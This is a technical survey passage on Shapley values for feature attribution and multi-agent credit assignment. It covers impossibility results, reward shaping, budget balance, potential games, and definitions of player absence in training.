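Kumar and colleagues' next example is a model that multiplies d independent features, each of which averages zero. If any feature is missing, the expected product is zero, so only the full set can produce a nonzero result. By symmetry, every feature gets f(x)/d, whatever its value.

For example, if a model multiplies three features with values 10, 0.1 and 2, it predicts 2, and each feature gets a credit of 2/3. Adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the prediction, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by 1 per cent. The equal credits don't show which feature to change. They are still a reasonable division, since the product needs all three factors and a 10 per cent rise in any of them raises it by 10 per cent.

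Even in a linear model, the sign of a feature's credit can be the opposite of the feature's effect on the prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the credit for a feature with value x, weight β and average μ as β(x − μ). If β is positive and x is below average, the credit is negative, although raising x would raise the prediction. Dividing the credit by x − μ recovers β in this case, but there is no such conversion for a curved function.

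Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average prediction is 2 − 2 = 0, so the credit for x equals the prediction:

| x | Prediction | Shapley credit | Slope at x | How to raise the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +3 | Raise x |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | +1 | Raise x |
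| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Impossible |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | −1 | Lower x |

At x = 1, a person who sees a credit of +2 might try to raise x, but any change to x makes the prediction worse. With one player, efficiency alone determines the credit, so every rule that satisfies efficiency gives the same +2.

This example matters most of the four for learning, because a learner needs the direction in which to change x. The values 0.5 and 1.5 have the same credit, but improving on them requires moving x in opposite directions. A learner that raised x whenever its credit was positive would pass the best value and stop only at about 2.4, where the credit falls to zero.

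Policy gradients avoid this particular mistake because they use the results of different actions to find a direction, rather than a single credit. If an agent's policy draws x from the same bell curve, the Shapley credit is the reward minus the average reward. Training with this credit is Williams's update with an ordinary baseline, and it correctly moves the average x towards 1.

A share can therefore work as a training signal if the differences between an agent's shares match the differences in the team's reward. They always match when there is only one player but may not when there are several, as with the agent whose share rewarded it for pushing a door that its teammate was already opening.

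### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- *Completeness.* The credits add up to the prediction minus its average over some reference inputs. This is efficiency under another name.
- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

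SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity. Suppose someone uses a feature's credit from either method to guess whether raising that feature a little would raise or lower the prediction. For any class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, their worst-case chance of being right when the prediction rises and their worst-case chance when it falls add up to at most 1, a total they could match by tossing a coin.

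The proof keeps the model the same near the actual input and changes it far away, which shifts the average prediction and therefore the credit. A suitable distant change can give the model any credit without altering its behaviour near the input. A rising model and a falling model can then have the same credit, so users can't use it to tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to the input, the model's slope always shows whether the model is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing.

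These are worst cases, so they also look at averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, they state that the credit and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time. Their stated condition on the reference inputs doesn't guarantee this. For example, if n is 2 and the only reference input is 0.8, the signs disagree about 2 per cent of the time. The claim holds if the reference inputs average zero.

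They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images, and tested two uses of credit on 20 examples per network. The first was predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the second was detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Slopes and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method worked well on images.

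The first test is a little unfair to SHAP because it counts a large positive credit as a recommendation to raise the feature. In a linear model with features spread evenly around their averages, that rule would be right only half the time, even though the credits contain all the information needed to answer correctly. But people do read credits this way, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published examples. The second test used only the size of the credit, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

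The theorem concerns a single credit at a single input. A learner receives credits for many actions and can compare them, so the theorem doesn't rule out training a policy with Shapley credit. Bilodeau and colleagues draw from it the advice to define the question first and then query the model directly. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to check a model's sensitivity to ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent, if its output can't change too abruptly. Their advice also applies to training, where C3 tries an agent's alternative actions and compares the rewards.

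### Irrelevant features with the most credit

Another criticism comes from logic. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) look for sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction, meaning that fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set is *irrelevant*.

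Huang and Marques-Silva searched small functions by brute force and found many in which an irrelevant feature received more Shapley credit than a relevant one. Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards.

One of their examples has four features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, it outputs 0. The first three features are the only minimal set whose values guarantee this output, so the fourth is irrelevant. If all inputs are equally likely, the fourth feature's Shapley value is 0.17 and the others get −0.12 each, so the irrelevant feature gets the most credit in absolute terms.

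However, a feature that is irrelevant in this sense needn't be a null player. When the first three features are unknown, learning that the fourth is 1 raises the chance of an output of 1 from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value correctly reflects that change because it measures effects on the average prediction, while Huang and Marques-Silva wanted a measure of what guarantees a prediction.

Changing the game fixes this without changing the axioms. Let v(S) be 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so it is now a null player and gets zero. Every relevant feature gets some credit, and in the example the first three get 1/3 each. However, Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any credit that respects relevance is likely to be slow to compute, even for some restricted classes of model. They propose a different measure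 of importance based on listing all the minimal sufficient sets, but this is also slow for complex models.

The proofs don't establish how often the problem occurs. For example, Huang and Marques-Silva also show that a relevant feature can get zero credit. With five features, their formula shows that this happens in at least 14 of the more than four billion possible functions, although they describe this lower bound as loose.

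This criticism only partly applies to training. Suppose the four features are the actions of four agents, and the output is the team's reward. When all four choose 1, agent 4 can't improve the result by changing its action. But 1 is still its best action, since the team never earns anything when agent 4 chooses 0, so positive credit for choosing 1 is a good training signal.

Giving a relevant feature zero credit is more worrying. In one example, the model outputs feature 2 if feature 3 is 1, and feature 1 otherwise. When all three features are 1, feature 3 gets zero credit because its effects in different coalitions cancel, as they did for the two lamp switches.

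### The defence for reinforcement learning

Beechey and colleagues accept that the choice of game matters and defend Shapley values on that basis. Their framework, SVERL, separates the influence of an agent's observed features on its behaviour, on the return it earns, and on a prediction of that return. Each of the three has its own game and its own Shapley values.

An example with two self-driving vehicles illustrates the choice of game. Both reach a junction where a road sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and both turn right. Vehicle A follows the arrow and would choose at random without it. Vehicle B can work out the turn from either the arrow or the distance. For A, the arrow gets credit of 0.5 for the right turn and the distance gets 0. For B, each gets 0.25. The vehicles act identically when they see the whole sign, so the difference in credit comes only from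 what they would do with part of it.

Neither feature gets any credit for the return, because the left and right routes are equally long. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work confused these questions by applying SHAP to predicted returns and treating the results as explanations of behaviour. In noughts and crosses between perfect players, every position leads to a draw, so the predicted return never varies and no square gets any credit for it. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the two squares it holds in that line get the most credit for the actual return, since they show the agent where to block.

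Beechey and colleagues mostly use conditional rather than interventional values, because computing interventional values can combine features into states that don't exist, where the policy's output is meaningless. They also point out that neural networks usually use every input to some extent, so credit for unused features is less of a problem in practice than in small examples.

They concede that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms" and that users can easily read too much into them. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Beechey and colleagues call for user studies of SVERL. This concern doesn't apply to training, because the learner can use the credits without anyone interpreting them.

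SVERL defines three kinds of credit, and the credit for actual return is closest to what a trainer wants. But SVERL assigns this credit to the information the agent observed, while a policy gradient needs credit for the action the agent chose, compared with its alternatives.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The critics haven't displaced Shapley values. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, though *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of a related paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023). Beechey and colleagues still justified their method by the four axioms in 2025. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still describes the Shapley value as the only attribution method that satisfies them, though it distinguishes the conditional and interventional versions.

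Much of the remaining disagreement is about which game to use. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. Li, Lee and Bareinboim's counterfactual replay applies a similar idea to training.

A better game can answer the objections about unused, duplicated and irrelevant features, but a feature's share of the credit still doesn't determine which way the feature should change. In the one-feature example, any credit that satisfies efficiency is f(x) minus some reference value. The inputs 0.5 and 1.5 get the same credit for every fixed reference, even though one needs to go up and the other down.

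## Whether credits should add up to the reward

Efficiency, the axiom that credits add up to the total reward, makes sense for dividing money. Nobody can pay out more than the total, and paying out less leaves some of it unclaimed. In training, whether the axiom matters depends on whether any learner adds the credits together. A single agent that gets credit at every step tries to maximise the sum of those credits, so changing the sum can change what it learns. In a team where each agent maximises its own credit, no agent's objective includes the sum over agents.

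### One learner and many steps

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and, many steps later, open a door for a reward of 1. It will learn faster if some of the reward arrives when it picks up the key. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes how RUDDER (Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) does this. RUDDER predicts the episode's return at every step and gives the agent the change in the prediction as its reward. Say the prediction is 0.2 at the start, 0.6 once the agent has the key and 1 once the door is open. The agent then gets 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If it leaves the room without the key, the prediction falls to 0, and the agent gets 0.2 followed by −0.2.

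The credits add up to 1 in one episode and 0 in the other, matching the reward the agent actually received in each. This property is called *return equivalence*. If every episode keeps its total, every policy keeps its expected total, so the best policy stays the best. A bonus that changes the totals can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that gets 0.4 whenever it picks up the key can get more reward by repeatedly dropping it and picking it up than by opening the door.

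The totals don't have to match exactly. *Potential-based reward shaping*, which dates from 1999, gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted total changes by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence its starting state. Suppose Φ is 0.4 with the key and 0 without it. Picking up the key earns 0.4γ, and dropping it one step later costs 0.4, which is also worth 0.4γ after discounting. The trick with the key no longer pays.

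So a single learner's total credit must equal its return, give or take a constant, and this must hold for the rewards the learner actually maximises. The φ-values of Li, Lee and Bareinboim add up correctly within each episode. But in the example with rooms A and B, an agent that treats each action's average φ-value as a fixed reward still chooses the wrong room, because the credit for entering a room depends partly on what the agent does there, and averaging removes that dependence.

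Kapoor and colleagues extend the idea to teams. Their method, TAR², spreads a reward that arrives at the end of an episode over the time steps, and then over the agents according to their contributions. They say that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the optimal policy. They rely on a theorem for games with several players: adding a shaping term to each player's reward leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. (A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by switching alone.)

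The theorem fits spreading credit over time better than it fits dividing credit among agents. In the theorem, every agent receives the full team reward plus a shaping term, so the credits of N agents add up to N times the reward plus a constant. Scaling the credits down makes them add up to the reward, but then each agent's share is fixed in advance, whatever the agent does. This theorem alone therefore can't justify a division based on contributions, because those shares depend on what each agent does.

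### Three properties that conflict

Now suppose that each agent in a team maximises its own credit. No rule satisfies efficiency, the null player axiom and alignment together, although each looks desirable. The example of the door that either of two agents can push open proves this, if an idle agent again counts as absent.

1. Both agents push, and the team earns 1. If agent 1 idled instead, the team would still earn 1. Aligned credit stays the same when the team's reward does, so agent 1 gets the same credit for pushing as for idling.
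2. An idle agent adds nothing to any coalition, so the null player axiom gives it 0. Agent 1 therefore gets 0 for pushing.
3. The same argument gives agent 2 a credit of 0. The credits add up to 0, but efficiency requires 1.

The conflict also arises without a tie. With the earlier penalty of 0.3 for each push, the second push lowers the team's reward, so alignment requires each agent to get less credit for pushing than the 0 it would get for idling. Both credits must therefore be negative, but efficiency requires them to add up to 0.4.

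Three familiar rules each give up a different property (the credits are for the door without a penalty):

| Rule | Credits if both push | Agent 1's credit if only agent 2 pushes | Efficiency | Null player | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | ½ and ½ | ½ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Difference reward | 0 and 0 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

Ding, Sun and colleagues average the equal split and the Shapley value, which keeps only efficiency. An idle agent gets ¼ and can raise this to ½ by pushing, even though pushing doesn't help the team. Weighting the agents differently doesn't fix this either, since the proof uses neither symmetry nor additivity.

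For a team of learners, efficiency is the least harmful of the three to give up. Without alignment, an agent can learn to hurt the team, and dropping the null player axiom adds noise. Dropping efficiency only changes the sum of the credits, which no agent uses.

### What Shapley credit maximises

Agents that follow Shapley credit still have a common objective, although it isn't the team's reward. In the formula for agent i's Shapley value, each coalition S that contains i has the weight (|S| − 1)!(n − |S|)!/n!. If absent agents are simply removed, agent i's action affects only these coalitions. The weight depends on the size of S and not on which member is under consideration, so one sum works for every agent:

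P = Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] × v(S), summed over all non-empty S.

When any agent changes its action, its Shapley credit and P change by the same amount. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) coalitions of size k, and multiplying this by the weight gives 1/k. P is therefore

(average value of one agent alone) + ½ (average value of a pair) + … + (1/n) v(N).

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced this quantity in 1989 and called it the *potential* of the game. It is different from the potential Φ used in reward shaping. Difference rewards have the same relationship to the team's actual reward, v(N), as Shapley values have to the game's potential.

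All coalition sizes count equally in an agent's credit, because larger coalitions are more likely to include that agent. In a team of ten, nine-tenths of the weight therefore falls on teams with at least one agent missing. If all ten agents always act together, those teams never occur.

Two agents are enough to show the harm. Agent 2 has only one action and earns 1 alone. Agent 1 chooses between A, which is useless alone but works well with agent 2, and B, which works well alone:

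| Agent 1's action | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Shapley credit | Difference reward | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Agent 1 maximises its Shapley credit by choosing B, so the team earns 2 instead of the 3 it could have earned. Agent 1 would maximise its difference reward by choosing A. B would be a sensible choice if agent 2 were missing more than a third of the time, and Shapley credit is calculated as if agent 2 were missing half the time.

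The same thing can happen when a model makes several suggestions. Suppose a model draws two recommendations independently from the same policy. A popular item suits 60 per cent of users, and another item suits the other 40 per cent. The reward is 1 if at least one recommendation suits the user. If the policy draws the popular item with probability p, the expected reward is

0.6p² + 0.4(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) = 0.4 + 1.2p − p²,

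which is highest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.76. One recommendation alone earns 0.4 + 0.2p on average, so the potential is

(0.4 + 0.2p) + ½(0.4 + 1.2p − p²) = 0.6 + 0.8p − 0.5p²,

which is highest at p = 0.8. There the expected reward is only 0.72, less than the 0.75 the model would get by tossing a fair coin for each recommendation.

The credits for each item show why:

| Credit rule | Popular item | Other item | p after training | Expected reward |
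|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the item itself suits the user | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | 0.6(1 − p/2) | 0.4(1 − (1 − p)/2) | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Difference reward | 0.6(1 − p) | 0.4p | 0.6 | 0.76 |

Training converges when the two items get equal credit. A duplicate adds nothing for the user, but Shapley credit is still split equally between two copies, so the model recommends the popular item too often. The loss in reward is smaller with four recommendations. Shapley credit then leads to p ≈ 0.64 and a reward of 0.923, compared with p ≈ 0.53 and a reward of 0.939 for the best policy.

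ShapE-GRPO uses this credit, multiplied by a constant, but its model generates each candidate with the earlier ones in context, which could let it avoid duplicates. If the two recommendations had separate policies, one could always offer the popular item and the other the alternative. Every user would then be satisfied, and neither policy could raise its Shapley credit by switching.

All these results assume that the trainer removes absent players. If the trainer instead redraws the absent players' actions from their policies, Shapley credit gives the right average gradient.

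### When the budget has to balance

Economists call efficiency *budget balance* and have studied its drawbacks for decades. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Bengt Holmström, 1982) considers partners who share what they produce but each bear the cost of their own effort. Suppose there are two partners, and effort e produces e and costs the partner who makes it e²/2. Their combined gain is largest when both choose e = 1, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1. If they split the output equally, each gets only half of any extra output and chooses e = ½. Together they then produce 1 at a total cost of ¼, so their combined gain falls from 1 to ¾.

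Holmström showed that no division of the output among the partners can make the best plan an equilibrium if the shares depend only on total output and always add up to it. An outsider can solve the problem by paying each partner the whole output minus a fixed fee. With a fee of 1, the partners receive 2 between them when both choose e = 1, which equals the output. If one partner lowers e to ½, the output is 1.5, the partners receive 1 between them, and the outsider keeps the remaining 0.5.

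A trainer is already an outsider of this kind, and it gives up nothing by handing out credits. A team's training reward also usually includes the penalties for its actions, so an equal split is aligned in training, but it doesn't work for partners who each bear the burden of their own effort.

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, justify the Shapley value without appealing to fairness. In their model, users report how much access to a network is worth to them, and a mechanism decides who gets access and what they pay. A mechanism that makes honest reporting each user's best strategy can't always both cover its costs exactly and serve the users who would maximise total welfare.

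Suppose serving either of two users costs 6, and serving both costs 8. If access is worth 5 to each user, a mechanism based on marginal contributions serves both and charges them 3 each, which leaves a deficit of 2. A mechanism based on the Shapley value charges them 4 each and covers the cost. But if access is worth 3.99 to user 1 and 5.99 to user 2, user 1 won't pay 4. User 2 would then have to pay 6 and drops out too, so neither is served, even though serving both would have created a gain of 1.98.

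Moulin and Shenker prove that the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case welfare loss among mechanisms that balance the budget and that groups of users can't manipulate by lying together. They also require that no user pays a negative price, that nobody loses by taking part, and that anyone can get access by bidding enough. The Shapley value's worst-case loss is the potential of the cost function minus the total cost. In the example, that is 6 + ½ × 8 − 8 = 2.

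They prefer budget-balanced mechanisms because these resist group manipulation and leave the designer more choice. Groups can easily exploit the mechanism based on marginal contributions, at the expense of whoever covers the deficit. In ordinary cooperative training, agents don't report private valuations and nobody has to cover a deficit, so this defence of the Shapley value doesn't apply.

### Rules that guarantee an equilibrium

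A shared potential prevents agents from cycling through the same joint actions when they change their actions one at a time, and only to raise their own credit. Each such change raises the potential, so with a finite number of joint actions, the agents must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, study games in which agents choose resources, such as links in a network. Each resource produces a reward that depends on who uses it, and a rule assigns credit to its users. They prove that a rule guarantees an equilibrium in every such game only if it is a generalised weighted Shapley value of some reward function. ("Generalised weighted" means that some agents may count for more than others, or take priority over them.) If the credits also have to add up to the real reward, the reward function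 in the Shapley value must be the real one.

Anyone who wants both budget balance and a guaranteed equilibrium in these games therefore has to use the Shapley family. But that argument depends mostly on budget balance, because difference rewards, which need not be budget-balanced, also guarantee an equilibrium. They fit the theorem because an agent's difference reward is its Shapley value in a rescaled game. The rescaled game is made by splitting the original into unanimity games, as in the proof of Shapley's theorem, and multiplying each piece by the number of agents in it. For the door that either agent can open, the pieces are 1 for agent 1, 1 for agent 2 and −1 for the pair. Rescaling changes the −1 to −2, which the agents share equally, so each gets 1 − 1 = 0, its difference reward.

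Budget balance can also prevent the optimum from being an equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a reward function with diminishing returns for which every weighted Shapley rule has games where even the best equilibrium earns only half the optimal reward. Under difference rewards, the optimum is always an equilibrium.

The guarantee can also disappear if the designer rescales Shapley credit. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) consider a platform with a fixed budget B for paying contributors, such as people who make videos. Each contributor decides whether to take part, at a cost the platform doesn't know. Under one rule, if the set S takes part, the platform pays B × φᵢ/v(S) to contributor i, where φᵢ is i's Shapley value. Even with diminishing returns and costs that are small compared with the budget, they found cases where this rule has no equilibrium,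 meaning that whoever takes part, someone would rather join or leave.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem. The total payment is always B, and when any contributor could earn that fixed total alone, the Shapley value splits it equally. Dividing by v(S) produces payments that are not Shapley values of the money paid out.

Paying for marginal contributions works better. Contributor i then gets B × [v(S) − v(S without i)]/v(S), and gains by joining if this exceeds the cost cᵢ. Rearranging gives

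v(S) × (1 − cᵢ/B) > v(S without i).

Joining is therefore worthwhile exactly when it raises the product of v(S) and the factor (1 − cⱼ/B) for each participant j. This product acts as a potential, so an equilibrium exists if every cost is below B.

With diminishing returns, every such equilibrium achieves at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best value the platform could have obtained within its budget if it had known the costs. Here λ is the largest cost as a fraction of the budget. The guarantee is 47 per cent for λ = 0.1 and approaches half as λ shrinks. No deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. The marginal payments usually add up to less than B, so the rule with the guaranteed equilibrium usually leaves some of the budget unspent.

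### Shapley's best reply

Alignment makes the best joint action an equilibrium, but worse equilibria may also exist, and learners can get stuck in one. Shapley credit sometimes removes these worse equilibria.

Marden and Roughgarden's *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation* gives an example with three sites worth 1, 1 and 0.414. One agent at a site earns the team the site's value, and two agents there together earn √2 ≈ 1.414 times that value. Agent 1 can choose site 1 or 2, and agent 2 can choose site 2 or 3. The best plan is for agent 1 to take site 1 and agent 2 to take site 2, which earns 2.

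Suppose agent 1 starts at site 2 and agent 2 at site 3, for a total of 1.414. Under difference rewards, neither agent gains by moving. Agent 2 gets 0.414 where it is and would get the same by joining agent 1. Under Shapley credit, two agents at site 2 get 0.707 each, so agent 2 moves there. Agent 1 can then raise its credit from 0.707 to 1 by moving to site 1, and the team reaches the best plan. The misaligned credit helps by drawing agent 2 to a site where it adds no more than before. Slightly different values would break the ties without changing the result.

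Two fractions measure the trade-off. The *price of anarchy* is the worst equilibrium's reward divided by the optimal reward, and the *price of stability* is the best equilibrium's reward divided by the optimal reward. Some papers, including Marden and Roughgarden's, invert these fractions. Designers usually want to know the lowest value each can take across a class of games. For games with square-root rewards like those above, every equilibrium under Shapley credit earns at least about 77 per cent of the optimum, compared with 71 per cent for the bad equilibrium under difference rewards.

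Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, calculate both measures for a simpler class of games, in which a resource earns its value once if any agent covers it. They consider rules that give each of j agents at a resource a fraction f(j) of its value. The Shapley value sets f(j) = 1/j. The difference reward gives a lone agent everything and gives several agents nothing. With at most k agents at a resource, their formulas give these guarantees:

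| Rule | Worst equilibrium, k = 2 | Best equilibrium, k = 2 | Worst equilibrium, k = 10 | Best equilibrium, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Difference reward | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Rule with the best worst case | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

A two-agent example reproduces the Shapley value's poor result for the best equilibrium. Agent 1 can only cover a resource worth 1, while agent 2 can cover the same resource or another worth 0.49. Agent 2 gets a Shapley credit of 0.5 for joining agent 1, so it joins. The team's reward is then 1 instead of the possible 1.49. This is the only equilibrium, so better exploration wouldn't help. Under difference rewards, agent 2 gets 0 for joining and 0.49 for covering the other resource, so the team reaches the optimum.

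Shapley credit has the better worst case in both columns, but its lead shrinks as k grows. For k = 10, the rule with the best worst case gives two agents at the same resource 0.418 of its value each, and three agents 0.254 each. These credits add up to 84 and 76 per cent of the value, so the best rule isn't efficient.

Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that if such a rule guarantees more than half the optimal value at the worst equilibrium, then in some problems the optimum is not an equilibrium. Agents can avoid this trade-off if they also know, roughly, the value of the best uncovered resource that they or the agents connected to them could reach. They can then switch between the difference reward and the rule with the best worst-case guarantee, which guarantees 63 per cent of the optimal value at the worst equilibrium and keeps the optimum as an equilibrium.

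The gap between Shapley credit and difference rewards is also small in a less artificial problem. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, assign ten vehicles to targets, where each vehicle succeeds with probability 0.8. They compare the two rules with one they designed to have the best worst case, and also test all three on 100,000 random problems:

| Rule | Guaranteed fraction of the optimum | Worst result in the random problems |
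|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Difference reward | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Designed rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The designed rule improves on the Shapley value by far more than the Shapley value improves on the difference reward. In this model, only the Shapley value always adds up to the reward, so the designed rule violates efficiency. In another simulation, where 100 stations stored popular files for nearby users, the designed rule beat the Shapley value both on average and in the worst case. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) extends this approach to agents that can observe only some of their teammates, and calculates the best rule for any network of who can observe whom.

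Shapley credit does better in theory when returns increase, so that each extra agent adds more than the last. Paccagnan and Marden prove that it then has the best possible worst-case guarantee. If j agents at a resource produce j² times its value, Shapley credit guarantees 1/n of the optimum for n agents. For ten agents that is only 10 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the difference reward. Efficiency doesn't explain this guarantee, because a rule that gives every agent the resource's basic value, however many agents are there, has the same one, even though its credits add up to only j times that value instead of j² times.

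The guarantee of half the optimum under diminishing returns doesn't require efficiency either. Marden and Roughgarden take it from a 2002 theorem by Adrian Vetta, which requires that each agent's credit be at least its marginal contribution and that the credits add up to no more than the reward. If we add each agent's optimal action to an equilibrium in turn, diminishing returns limit the total gain to at most the sum of the agents' marginal contributions if each switched alone. Each agent's credit after switching would be at least that contribution, but no more than its current credit, because no agent at an equilibrium can gain credit by switching. The current credits add up to at most the equilibrium's reward, so the optimum is at most twice that reward. Shapley credit and difference rewards both meet the theorem's conditions on credit.

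Marden and Roughgarden show that the guarantee for Shapley credit also covers agents that never settle on fixed actions, as long as each does about as well over time as it would have by always taking its best single action. *Efficiency and the Redistribution of Welfare* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2012) proves a similar result for people who divide their effort among projects. But an equal split within each project may secure only 1/k of the optimum when k people work on a project, even if the project's value is a simple weighted sum of their efforts.

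Bachrach and colleagues also show that no rule for dividing each project's value can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum when efforts are complementary. If a project needs everybody and nobody is working on it, one person's effort earns nothing, so everyone idling is an equilibrium under both the Shapley value and difference rewards. Learners with random policies can escape this equilibrium because their teammates sometimes work by chance, but under either rule the learning signal is weak if that rarely happens.

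## What it means for a player to be absent

Shapley's axioms govern how credit depends on the coalition values v(S), but not how those values are set. A peasant is absent from the cornfield when he stays at home, but absence has no such natural meaning for an agent in a trained team, so the trainer has to decide what happens when an agent is absent. Each decision defines a different game with its own Shapley values.

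### Five kinds of absence

Existing methods use at least five definitions:

- *Delete the player.* *Who Deserves the Reward?* takes a worker agent's part out of the recorded run and credits the worker with the fall in reward.
- *Mask its output.* In CCPO, the method of Li and colleagues, the solver sees the problem but not the first model's reasoning.
- *Clamp it to a fixed action.* The wonderful life utility replaces the agent's action with a default, such as idling.
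- *Resample it from a reference policy.* Counterfactual replay can redraw an action from any default policy the trainer picks, such as one that chooses at random.
- *Resample it from its current policy.* C3 draws alternative messages from the model it is training. COMA averages over alternative actions in the same way, using a critic.

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) calculated Shapley values for the same trained agents under different definitions of absence. In a game of harvesting apples, absent agents either stood still, moved at random or used a teammate's actions. Standing still and using a teammate's actions gave credits that differed by 73.1 units of reward on average, which is a large gap given that the whole team earned about 450 and had five productive agents. The credits from random actions and a teammate's actions differed by only 20.5.

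Heuillet and colleagues prefer to have absent agents stand still rather than act randomly. They argue that random agents do damage, such as killing apple trees, and so lower everyone's credit. But Shapley credits add up to the full team's reward minus the reward with everybody absent, and the full team's reward is the same either way. So if random actions lower the total credit, a team of random agents must have earned more than a team of idle ones.

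The definition of absence can matter more than the credit rule. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used credit to choose which agent's prompt to improve in teams of language models. When absence meant deleting the agent and the choice was made by Shapley value, the improved teams solved 44.2 per cent of tasks. When absence meant keeping the agent's old prompt and presence meant using an improved one, choosing by Shapley value raised this by 4.9 points, to 49.1 per cent. Under that second definition, a simpler credit rule that measured the effect of changing one prompt at a time gave 48.0 per cent, only 1.1 points lower than Shapley value.

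Within a single game, the two rules usually ranked agents similarly, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82. The main exception was a benchmark where two agents had the same role, where the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 because removing either agent made little difference. Changing one agent at a time used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

### Redrawing absent players from their current policies

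Suppose a team acts once, and each agent i draws its action aᵢ independently from its own policy πᵢ. To find v(S), keep the actions that the members of S took and redraw everyone else's from their current policies. On average this gives v(S) = E[R | a_S], where a_S stands for the actions of S. The marginal contribution of agent i is then

E[R | a_S, aᵢ] − E[R | a_S].

A policy gradient multiplies this credit by ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ) and averages over episodes. The second term doesn't depend on aᵢ, and the agents choose independently, so it acts as a baseline and has no average effect. Averaging the first term over the actions of S leaves E[R | aᵢ], the expected reward when agent i takes aᵢ and its teammates follow their policies. The average update is therefore

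Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) × E[R | aᵢ] × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ) = ∇ᵢJ, summed over the actions aᵢ,

which is the team's true gradient for agent i's parameters. S has dropped out, so every coalition gives the same answer. So does any weighted average over coalitions, provided the weights are fixed and add up to 1. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and COMA's credit, which is the contribution to the full team, all qualify. A rule that always used one arbitrary coalition would qualify too, although it would generally violate symmetry and efficiency.

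These rules differ in noise. For a given action aᵢ, the contribution to any coalition averages E[R | aᵢ] − J, which is the contribution to the empty coalition. Every other contribution is this number plus noise from the teammates' actions. If the trainer knows the coalition values exactly, no weighted average of these contributions can be less noisy than the contribution to the empty coalition, and the Shapley value is usually noisier.

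The contribution to the empty coalition also requires more averaging than COMA's credit, because it averages over what all the teammates might do, while COMA's credit averages only over agent i's own actions. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* compares COMA with a learner that knows the average value of each of its own actions, and proves a bound on COMA's extra variance that doesn't grow with the size of the team.

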